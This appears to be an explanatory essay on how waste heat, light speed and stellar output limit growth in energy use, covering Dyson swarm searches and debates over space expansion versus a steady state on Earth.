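The collectors would also have to avoid one another. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates how long they would last if their orbits became random. A collector crosses the swarm several times during each orbit, and the more of the sky the other collectors cover, the more likely it is to hit one. The average time before a collision is roughly

orbital period / (2π × share of the sky covered)

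In a complete swarm of solar collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun, the average time before a collision would be about two months. Each high-speed crash would produce hundreds of fragments that can destroy other collectors, so the swarm could turn to rubble within days. If the swarm covered only 1% of the sky, the average time before a collision would be 16 years.

Builders would choose orbits that don't cross, and steer back any collectors that strayed. Lacki's result shows that they could never stop steering. If they did, the pull of planets or companion stars would make the orbits cross within millions of years, and sunlight would push the collectors off course. *Dust to Dust* (2026) compares this with the risk to satellites around Earth, where debris from one collision can cause others.

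### How much growth would the Sun allow?

Even a civilisation that solved all these problems would gain little time if its energy use kept growing steadily. Peters's partial swarm would produce about 750 billion times the power people use now, and energy use growing at 2% a year would reach that level in about 1,380 years. Capturing the other 96% of the Sun's output would allow only 160 more years of growth.

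The civilisation would then need a second Sun's worth of energy within 35 years and two more in the 35 years after that. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is 4.4 light years away and about twice as bright as the Sun, so it would meet the extra demand for about 55 years.

### The speed of light

To keep growing, the civilisation would have to reach new stars at an increasing rate. Suppose it uses all the starlight within a distance R of the Sun, and the stars are evenly spread. If ρ is the amount of starlight produced in each unit of volume, its total power is

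P = (4/3)πR³ρ

If the edge of its territory moves outwards at speed v, the power grows each year by a fraction

(1/P) × dP/dt = 3v/R

The edge can't move faster than light, which travels one light year per year, so the growth rate can't exceed 3/R a year, with R in light years. This limit falls to 2% a year at 150 light years and 1% at 300.

Nachtrieb and Smith derive the same rule and call it the Asimov limit, after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The table uses their estimate that nearby stars emit about one Sun's worth of light for every 250 cubic light years.

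| Growth per year | Radius at which growth must slow | Starlight within it (Suns) | Years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 light years | 450,000 | 4,380 |
| 2% | 150 light years | 57,000 | 2,100 |
| 3% | 100 light years | 17,000 | 1,360 |

Most nearby stars are dimmer than the Sun, so these totals are probably too high. But halving the starlight would bring the 2% limit forward by only 35 years. Travel speed matters more. If ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, 2% growth would end about 1,750 years from now, when they had spread 15 light years and reached less than 60 times the Sun's light. These dates also assume that builders complete a swarm as soon as they arrive at a star.

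By Nachtrieb and Smith's own formula, a civilisation growing 15% a year would reach the light-speed limit only 20 light years from the Sun, long before it had spread across the galaxy. This contradicts their claim that expanding across the galaxy would provide a few more centuries of growth at AI-driven rates.

After reaching the limit, a civilisation could keep expanding, but its power would grow only with the cube of time. Farther out, the galaxy's shape would slow growth even more. Most of its stars lie in a disc about 100,000 light years across and one or two thousand thick. Once the civilisation's territory is wider than the disc is thick, it can gain stars only around its rim. Its volume then grows with the square of its radius R instead of the cube, and the maximum growth rate falls to 2c/R. At a radius of 10,000 light years, that is 0.02% a year, a rate at which power doubles in about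 3,500 years.

Beyond the galaxy, the accelerating expansion of the universe sets a final limit on growth, because it is moving distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated the present distance of the farthest galaxies that probes launched now could ever reach.

| Speed of probe (share of light speed) | Greatest distance (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
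| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion |

By the paper's estimate, launching the probes would take at most six hours of a swarm's power. This assumes very small probes, each carrying a 30-gram machine that could build everything else on arrival. With 500-tonne machines, the launches would take between 750 and 11,400 years.

Even the largest energy source in the table could not sustain exponential growth for long. If 4.1 billion galaxies were all as bright as ours, energy use growing at 2% a year would match their combined output in about 3,900 years, but light would need billions of years to reach the farthest of them.

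### Expansion without growth in energy use

In a 2025 paper on luminosity and mass as limits to growth, Haqq-Misra and colleagues treat a civilisation's energy use and territory separately, although Kardashev's scale makes it easy to assume that the two grow together. They define a "luminosity limit" as the most starlight a civilisation could collect within a given distance from home. No civilisation could use all of that light, because every conversion loses some useful energy.

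A civilisation can also spread widely while using far less energy than the limit. In one of the team's ten scenarios for the next thousand years, people live as far out as Neptune but use only about a third more energy than today. In the most energy-intensive scenario, the civilisation extends to the edge of the solar wind and uses about a billionth of the Sun's output. Travel between planets therefore doesn't by itself imply that energy use will grow as much as Dyson expected.

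The paper is less convincing when it draws the limit as a line on a graph. The line joins the planetary, stellar, galactic and universal levels of the Kardashev scale, so the energy available seems to rise smoothly with distance. But a swarm at Mercury's distance could collect all the Sun's light, and a civilisation expanding beyond that would gain almost no more energy until it reached another star. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would capture about 35,000 times as much light as the line allows at that distance.

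This affects the paper's examples of civilisations that exceed the limit. One is star-lifting, which means removing gas from a star to stop it from swelling into a red giant. Haqq-Misra and colleagues place star-lifting above the limit, but their highest estimate of the energy it needs is only a fifth of the Sun's output.

### Stars as fuel

A civilisation could exceed the limit by using a star's mass as fuel. The Sun will turn about 0.07% of its mass into light during its ten-billion-year life. By Einstein's equation E = mc², converting all its mass to energy would release about 1,500 times as much. Nobody knows a practical way to do that. Fusing all the Sun's hydrogen would release about 0.5% of the Sun's mass as energy, and matter falling onto a neutron star releases 10 to 20% of its own mass.

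A star's mass is a stock, unlike its light, which is a flow, so the formula for the life of a stock applies. If energy use started at today's level and grew by 2% a year, converting all the Sun's mass to energy would meet demand for about 2,900 years, and fusing its hydrogen would meet it for about 2,600. Either way, people would use up the Sun little more than a thousand years after their energy use matched its present output.

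They could not shed the heat either. In the last year of complete conversion, they would use as much power as 300 billion Suns give off. To radiate that much heat at room temperature, they would need a sphere 15 light years in radius. Moving away from Earth avoids the planet's heat limit, but any region of space can radiate only so much heat.

Haqq-Misra's co-author Clément Vidal has proposed that some civilisations may already live this way. In certain pairs of stars, a dense star pulls gas from its companion, and Vidal suggests some of these pairs could be living or technological "stellivores" that feed on the gas. The paper suggests checking whether such pairs control their feeding or steer towards new stars. Ordinary gravity explains the flow of gas, so there is no good evidence for stellivores yet.

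### Searching for waste heat

Dyson's proposal is testable because a swarm has to get rid of the energy it collects. At twice Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, the swarm would stay at about 5 °C and glow in infrared light. The star would look too dim in visible light and too bright in infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) notes that this would happen whatever the builders used the energy for. The same would happen without a central plan if many independent groups each added collectors.

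Serious searches began in the 1980s with IRAS, the first satellite to map the sky in infrared. Wright's review covers several, including a search of nearby stars by Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura and a survey of IRAS sources by the physicist Richard Carrigan. *Project Hephaistos* (2024) combined measurements from three later surveys to look for swarms with temperatures between 100 and 700 K. James Annis and later Roger Griffith's team looked for galaxies with swarms around many of their stars.

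| Search | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annis, 1999 | More than 100 galaxies | No good candidates |
| Jugaku and Nishimura, 2004 | 384 nearby Sun-like stars | No good candidates |
| Carrigan, 2009 | 250,000 infrared sources | 16 candidates, 4 of them good |
| Griffith and colleagues, 2015 | About 100,000 galaxies | None turning more than 85% of its starlight into heat |
| *Project Hephaistos* | About 5 million stars | 7 candidates |

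Dust is the main source of false alarms, because it also absorbs starlight and gives off infrared. Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022) reports Carrigan's 16 candidates, but according to Wright's review, the best four were probably distant red giants, old stars often surrounded by dust. Griffith's team found 50 galaxies that could be turning more than half their starlight into heat, but dust warmed by young stars can explain such galaxies.

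The seven Hephaistos candidates are all small, dim stars. In 2024 Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources close to three of them. They concluded that dusty galaxies far behind the stars were probably producing both the radio waves and the extra infrared. Sharper radio images of one source later showed that it was a distant galaxy with an active black hole. The other four candidates may have the same explanation. Even a one-in-a-million chance of such an alignment would produce about five false candidates among five million stars.

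### What can the failed searches say about growth?

If astronomers search N stars and find nothing, probably no more than about 3/N of such stars have what they were looking for. For five million stars, that is fewer than one in a million. If the four unexplained candidates were real, the limit would rise to about two in a million. Both limits hold only if the filters didn't remove real swarms along with the dusty stars.

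But these limits apply to the product of two unknowns: the share of stars with a long-lived technological civilisation, and the share of those civilisations that build a swarm. A small product could mean that civilisations are rare, or that they are common but stop growing. Gurovich prefers the second explanation, arguing that waste heat and other constraints stop exponential growth before any civilisation can use a star's whole output. The search results fit that explanation, but they would be the same if we were alone in the galaxy.

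Some swarms would also escape detection. According to *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024), a swarm around the Sun at 225 times Earth's distance would have a temperature of only 20 K, well below the range that Hephaistos covered. Partial swarms are harder to find too, because the search looked for stars that had lost at least about a tenth of their light. The civilisations in all ten of Haqq-Misra and colleagues' scenarios would use far too little energy to show up, even the one that spreads across the whole solar system.

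## Must a lasting civilisation expand beyond its planet?

A civilisation whose energy use grows by 1% a year has to leave its planet or stop growing within about a thousand years. If its energy use levels off, it could stay until its star grows too bright, which for Earth is about a billion years away. Some writers still want people to expand into space, because they value growth, because they want as many good lives as possible, or because a single disaster could kill everyone on one planet. Others prefer a steady life on Earth, or think space settlements would create more danger than they removed.

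### The argument in three premises

The argument that growth leads into space has three premises:

1. Energy use will keep growing, or ought to.
2. A planet can supply only so much energy and shed only so much heat.
3. People can collect and use energy away from the planet before growth reaches those ceilings.

Physics establishes only the premise that a planet limits energy use. Whether energy use will keep growing depends on people and economies, and whether it should is a question of values. Using energy in space is physically possible, but people may not build the collectors in time.

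At 2% growth, energy use would reach the 6 K threshold of 10,400 terawatts in about 315 years. To keep growing at that rate without adding more heat on the ground, people would have to build 208 terawatts of capacity in space the following year, ten times what the world uses now. At the 100 kilowatts per tonne that SpaceX hopes to achieve, the satellites would weigh about as much as all the steel the world makes in a year, so a very large space industry would already have to exist by then.

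For the first thousand years, growth beyond Earth would have to rely on artificial structures and lifeless worlds in our own solar system. Balbi and Lingam cite estimates that making another planet habitable could take up to 100,000 years, and that reaching the nearest stars with chemical rockets could take about as long.

### Three trajectories

Balbi and Lingam, whose model supplied the waste-heat limits used earlier, describe three possible futures for a technological species:

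- It keeps growing on its planet until it makes the planet uninhabitable.
- Its energy use levels off or falls.
- It moves energy use into space.

Growth to the point of extinction is the least plausible of these if waste heat is the only danger. Machines stop producing waste heat when they are turned off, so extinction would require people to keep adding machines while the heat was killing them. Balbi and Lingam note that growth might instead cause a collapse with survivors, who would then use less energy.

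A civilisation that stays on its planet has to stop growing almost completely. At 0.1% growth a year, energy use would still reach the 6 K threshold in about 6,200 years. To stay below it for a billion years, growth would have to average less than 0.0000007% a year.

Expansion into space only postpones the end of growth in energy use, because the speed of light would stop 2% growth about 2,100 years from now. Any civilisation that lasts much longer must let its energy use level off or grow extremely slowly, wherever it lives. Expansion affects how much energy it can use by then.

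A civilisation could also combine expansion with a steady state on Earth. In the fastest-growing scenario by Haqq-Misra and colleagues, Earth's atmosphere returns to the composition it had before farming, while AI systems build across the solar system. Balbi and Lingam suggest moving energy-intensive industry to lifeless worlds, where its heat would harm no one. Energy use on Earth must still level off in all these cases, so expansion can't replace a steady state there.

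### Growth or rationing

Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and Blue Origin, makes the best-known case for growth in space. In an essay reprinted by Fast Company, he says energy use has historically grown 3% a year and calculates that, at this rate, people would have to cover the whole Earth with solar cells within a couple of hundred years. He argues that efficiency won't prevent this because the 3% already includes past improvements. Flying one person across the United States took 109 gallons of fuel half a century ago and takes 24 now, but cheaper flights led people to fly more.

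Bezos concludes that people who stay on Earth will face rationing, and that their grandchildren will live worse than they do. In a 2019 speech, he described the choice as one between "stasis and rationing" and "dynamism and growth", according to The Space Review's *Blue Moon and the infrastructure of space settlement* (2019). He proposed large artificial colonies near Earth, based on designs that the physicist Gerard O'Neill promoted in the 1970s.

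Part of this argument is political. When the total supply of energy grows, poor people can use more without anyone else using less. If the total is fixed, every increase has to come from someone else's share or from better use of the same energy.

Bezos's arithmetic is sound for the growth rate he assumes. Covering the whole planet with 20%-efficient solar panels would produce about 15,800 terawatts, and energy use growing 3% a year would reach that in 224 years. At the past decade's growth rate of 1.4%, it would take about 480 years.

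The conclusion about rationing is weaker. With a stable population, a constant energy supply gives each generation as much as the last, and better technology could still improve people's lives. Waste heat would not force people to ration energy if they were satisfied with less than a hundred times what an American uses now.

Bezos's demand for growth is also partly a wish. "We want to keep using more energy per capita," he said (Fortune, 2016). Many people may share that wish, but it doesn't follow from the planet's limits.

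### The cost of delay and the cost of never leaving

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gives a reason for expansion that doesn't depend on rising demand. He argues that starlight now going to waste could support an enormous number of worthwhile lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each one, every century of delay would mean about 10²³ fewer lives, or more than 10¹³ fewer for each second.

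This seems to be a reason to hurry, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Suppose the stars stay usable for a billion years. Raising the chance of eventual expansion by one percentage point is then worth 1% of that time:

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10 million years of delay

By the same calculation, people should accept a delay of 1,000 years if it raises the chance of eventual expansion by more than 0.0001 percentage points.

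A civilisation that never expanded beyond Earth would forgo almost all the lives it could otherwise support. Ten billion people at a time, each living for a century, would add up to 10¹⁷ lives on Earth over a billion years, while our local supercluster could support 10³⁰ over the same period. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, so even a contented civilisation could count as an existential catastrophe if it never left Earth.

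These conclusions assume that value adds up across people and that future lives count about as much as present ones. Many philosophers deny that failing to create a happy person harms anyone, so they don't count lives that never begin as a loss.

Bostrom also considers utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today could live long enough to benefit from expansion, these utilitarians would see extinction as a very serious disaster, but one comparable to world poverty or disease. If some people could live that long, they would have a reason to hurry expansion, because others might die of old age first. On any of these views, the argument is about how good expansion would be and doesn't show that a civilisation must expand to last.

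### The case for a steady state

The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill defended an economy without growth in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He thought that rich countries needed a fairer distribution of wealth more than they needed higher production. He wrote that a constant population and stock of capital implied "no stationary state of human improvement", because people could still improve their culture, morals and way of life. He also wanted to keep some land wild, and hoped that people would choose to end growth long before they had to.

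From the 1970s, the economist Herman Daly developed this idea into a detailed proposal for a steady-state economy, in which the population and the stock of goods stay roughly constant and people maintain them with as little energy and material as they can. Daly distinguished growth, which means using more energy and material, from development, which means getting better results from the same amount. Growth becomes "uneconomic" when further growth does more harm than good, which could happen well before energy use reaches a physical ceiling.

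Daly accepted that this would require a kind of rationing. Governments would auction a limited number of rights to extract resources and set minimum and maximum incomes so that the rich could not buy everything. He would tell a critic like Bezos that fair limits on resource use are better than growth that makes people worse off.

A steady state in energy use lasts only if nearly everyone keeps to the limit. If groups responsible for only 0.1% of the world's energy use kept growing at 2% a year while everyone else's use stayed constant, they would use as much as the rest of the world combined in about 350 years. A steady state therefore needs either a lasting agreement or an authority that can enforce the limit. This is one of the better reasons to expect growth to continue even if most people want no more energy than they have.

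Murphy expects economic growth to end on a fixed energy supply and doubts that expanding into space could keep it going. In *2025: A Space Absurdity* (2025), Murphy points out that the International Space Station recycles less than half its oxygen, needs supplies about every 45 days and costs more than $1 million per occupant per day. No sealed habitat has kept people alive for longer than 16 months. By Murphy's estimate, 25 years of radiation on the surface of the Moon or Mars would double a person's lifetime risk of cancer.

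These are good reasons to doubt that millions of people will soon live in space, though settlers could avoid much of the radiation by living underground. These reasons matter less to the argument about energy, because solar collectors and computers don't need oxygen. Growth in space might involve very few people if machines could build and repair one another.

### Would settlements make people safer?

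Many advocates see space settlements as insurance, because settlers could survive a disaster that killed everyone on Earth. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settlements would make such disasters more likely. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, identifies four main worries in the book:

- Weapons in space would increase the risk of nuclear war on Earth.
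- Building and running space infrastructure could lead to an authoritarian world state.
- People could use the technology for deflecting asteroids to aim them at Earth.
- A colony on Mars would eventually fight a devastating war with Earth.

Ian Crawford's *Book Review* (2022) summarises Deudney's argument that a world government on an Earth without colonies would have no outside enemies and little need for military power. Once people settled other worlds, that government would be one among many and might become oppressive in order to defend itself. Deudney also fears that settlers could evolve into beings that have little in common with humans and might even wipe us out.

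Deudney would give up colonies and large structures in space for at least several centuries, which would rule out most plans for growth beyond Earth. But he accepts that "humanity must leave the Earth to survive" in the very long term.

The asteroid argument depends on how rare natural impacts are. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that an asteroid or comet will destroy humanity's future this century at about one in a million. If the chance is that low, even a small risk of someone deliberately redirecting an asteroid towards Earth could outweigh the benefit of being able to deflect one. Crawford thinks Deudney is probably right about this as long as rival powers in space answer to no common authority.

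Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* gives reasons for less concern. A redirected asteroid could take years to arrive, and astronomers could see its orbit change. An attacker who already had nuclear missiles would gain little from an asteroid weapon.

Crawford's main reply is that settlements could belong to a federal world government from the start. Messages can now cross the solar system faster than they could cross the thirteen American states in 1787. The argument works only within the solar system, because a government on Earth would wait almost nine years for a reply from Alpha Centauri and could hardly govern people there.

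Milligan sees no compelling reason to expect that space will either solve society's problems or make them dramatically worse. No colonies exist yet, so Deudney's predictions rest on comparisons with rival states on Earth. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* reports that he derives them from 12 general propositions about geopolitics. Comparisons with states on Earth show that wars between worlds are possible, but not how likely they are.

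A pause of a few centuries is compatible with Bostrom's argument, since almost nothing would be lost if people expanded afterwards. But the pause might become permanent. Crawford worries that people could miss a narrow window for establishing themselves in space, and *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* warns that sceptical arguments could delay or prevent human flourishing there. By Bostrom's reasoning, the pause is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than it raises the risk of never leaving Earth.

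### Does the silent sky show that growth must end?

Another argument against expansion is that no civilisation seems to have done it. The galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, and the astrophysicist Michael Hart calculated in 1975 that settlers spreading at a tenth of the speed of light could cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If technological civilisations are common, it is surprising that none has reached us, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

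Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) suggest in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that no civilisation can sustain exponential growth. Fast-growing civilisations would collapse, and those that lasted would grow too slowly to have filled the galaxy. Our failure to detect other civilisations would then mean only that none keeps growing exponentially, and many slow-growing ones could still exist.

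As evidence, they cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari as intelligent people whose population did not grow exponentially, and Easter Island as a place where people probably ran down their resources and then declined in number. The Easter Island example has since become much weaker, because a 2024 study of ancient DNA from the islanders by J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues found no sign of a population collapse before Europeans arrived. The !Kung San show that people can live without rapid growth, but not that a slow-growing society would develop spacecraft.

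Slow growth may also fail to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations. If settlers moved 10 light years at a time and waited 100,000 years before each new move, they would still cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years in about a billion years, a tenth of its age. Going from one settled star to 100 billion in that time requires average growth of only 0.0000025% a year. The galaxy would stay mostly empty only if nearly all old civilisations never started spreading, stopped, or collapsed.

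*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) describes how a civilisation could also keep its settled regions stable while expanding at the edges. The paper also argues that if resource limits stop only some civilisations, and only before they reach other stars, those limits can't explain why we see no sign of the rest.

Even if the sustainability solution is possible, the silence may be only weak evidence for it. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that long-term expansion is impossible. If it is possible, assume that any other technological civilisation in the galaxy would have spread far enough for us to notice. The effect of the silence then depends on how likely it is that another such civilisation ever arose:

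| Chance that another civilisation arose | Chance that expansion is impossible, given the silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

If civilisations are very rare, the silence is weak evidence about growth, as are the failed searches for Dyson swarms. Haqq-Misra and Baum are right that the silence makes their explanation somewhat more likely, but how much more depends on how common civilisations are, which nobody knows.

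They also acknowledge that the silence does not prove that humanity must develop sustainably to avoid collapse. Growth might reach its limit only after a civilisation has settled its whole solar system, and humanity might succeed where others failed. Likavčan (2024), in *The Grass of the Universe*, goes further and interprets the solution as ruling out civilisations that colonise solar systems or galaxies. The original paper doesn't support that interpretation, because it says slow-growing civilisations could still settle space.

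### Three reasons to leave

Arguments for expansion often combine reasons that have very different deadlines.

| Reason for leaving Earth | When it would matter | Depends on rising energy use? |
|---|---|---|
| To keep growing | In 200 to 600 years, at 1 to 3% growth | Yes |
| To survive a disaster on Earth | At any time | No |
| To outlast the Sun's brightening | In 1 to 2 billion years | No |

A backup settlement would have to survive without supplies from Earth, but it could be small compared with the scales considered in the energy argument. A million people using energy at the American rate would need 10 gigawatts, or 0.05% of what the world uses now.

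Bezos rejects this reason for going to space and says the top of Mount Everest is a "garden paradise" compared with Mars. After most disasters, Earth would still have breathable air and plenty of water, so shelters underground or on remote islands could protect people from many of the same dangers at much lower cost. A distant settlement would be more useful against something that made the whole planet uninhabitable or hunted down survivors.

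Natural disasters of that kind are rare. Ord put the total natural risk to humanity's future at about 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 from human activities. These are personal estimates, but if they are roughly right, the value of a backup settlement beyond Earth depends mainly on whether wars and engineered diseases would spread to it.

The Sun's brightening is the only one of these reasons that is physically unavoidable. The Sun gets about 1% brighter every 100 million years as its core contracts and heats up. Climate models put the start of a runaway greenhouse effect on Earth at roughly 10% to 21% above today's brightness, which the Sun will reach in about one to two billion years.

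Even then, people might be able to stay on Earth. A sunshade roughly the size of Antarctica, placed between Earth and the Sun, could block a tenth of the sunlight. In 2001, Don Korycansky and colleagues proposed moving Earth slowly outwards by steering a large asteroid or comet past it about once every 6,000 years. Each pass would transfer a little of Jupiter's orbital energy to Earth. Both schemes would require people to work in space, but not to keep increasing their energy use. The schemes could keep Earth habitable until the Sun begins to swell into a red giant, in about five billion years.
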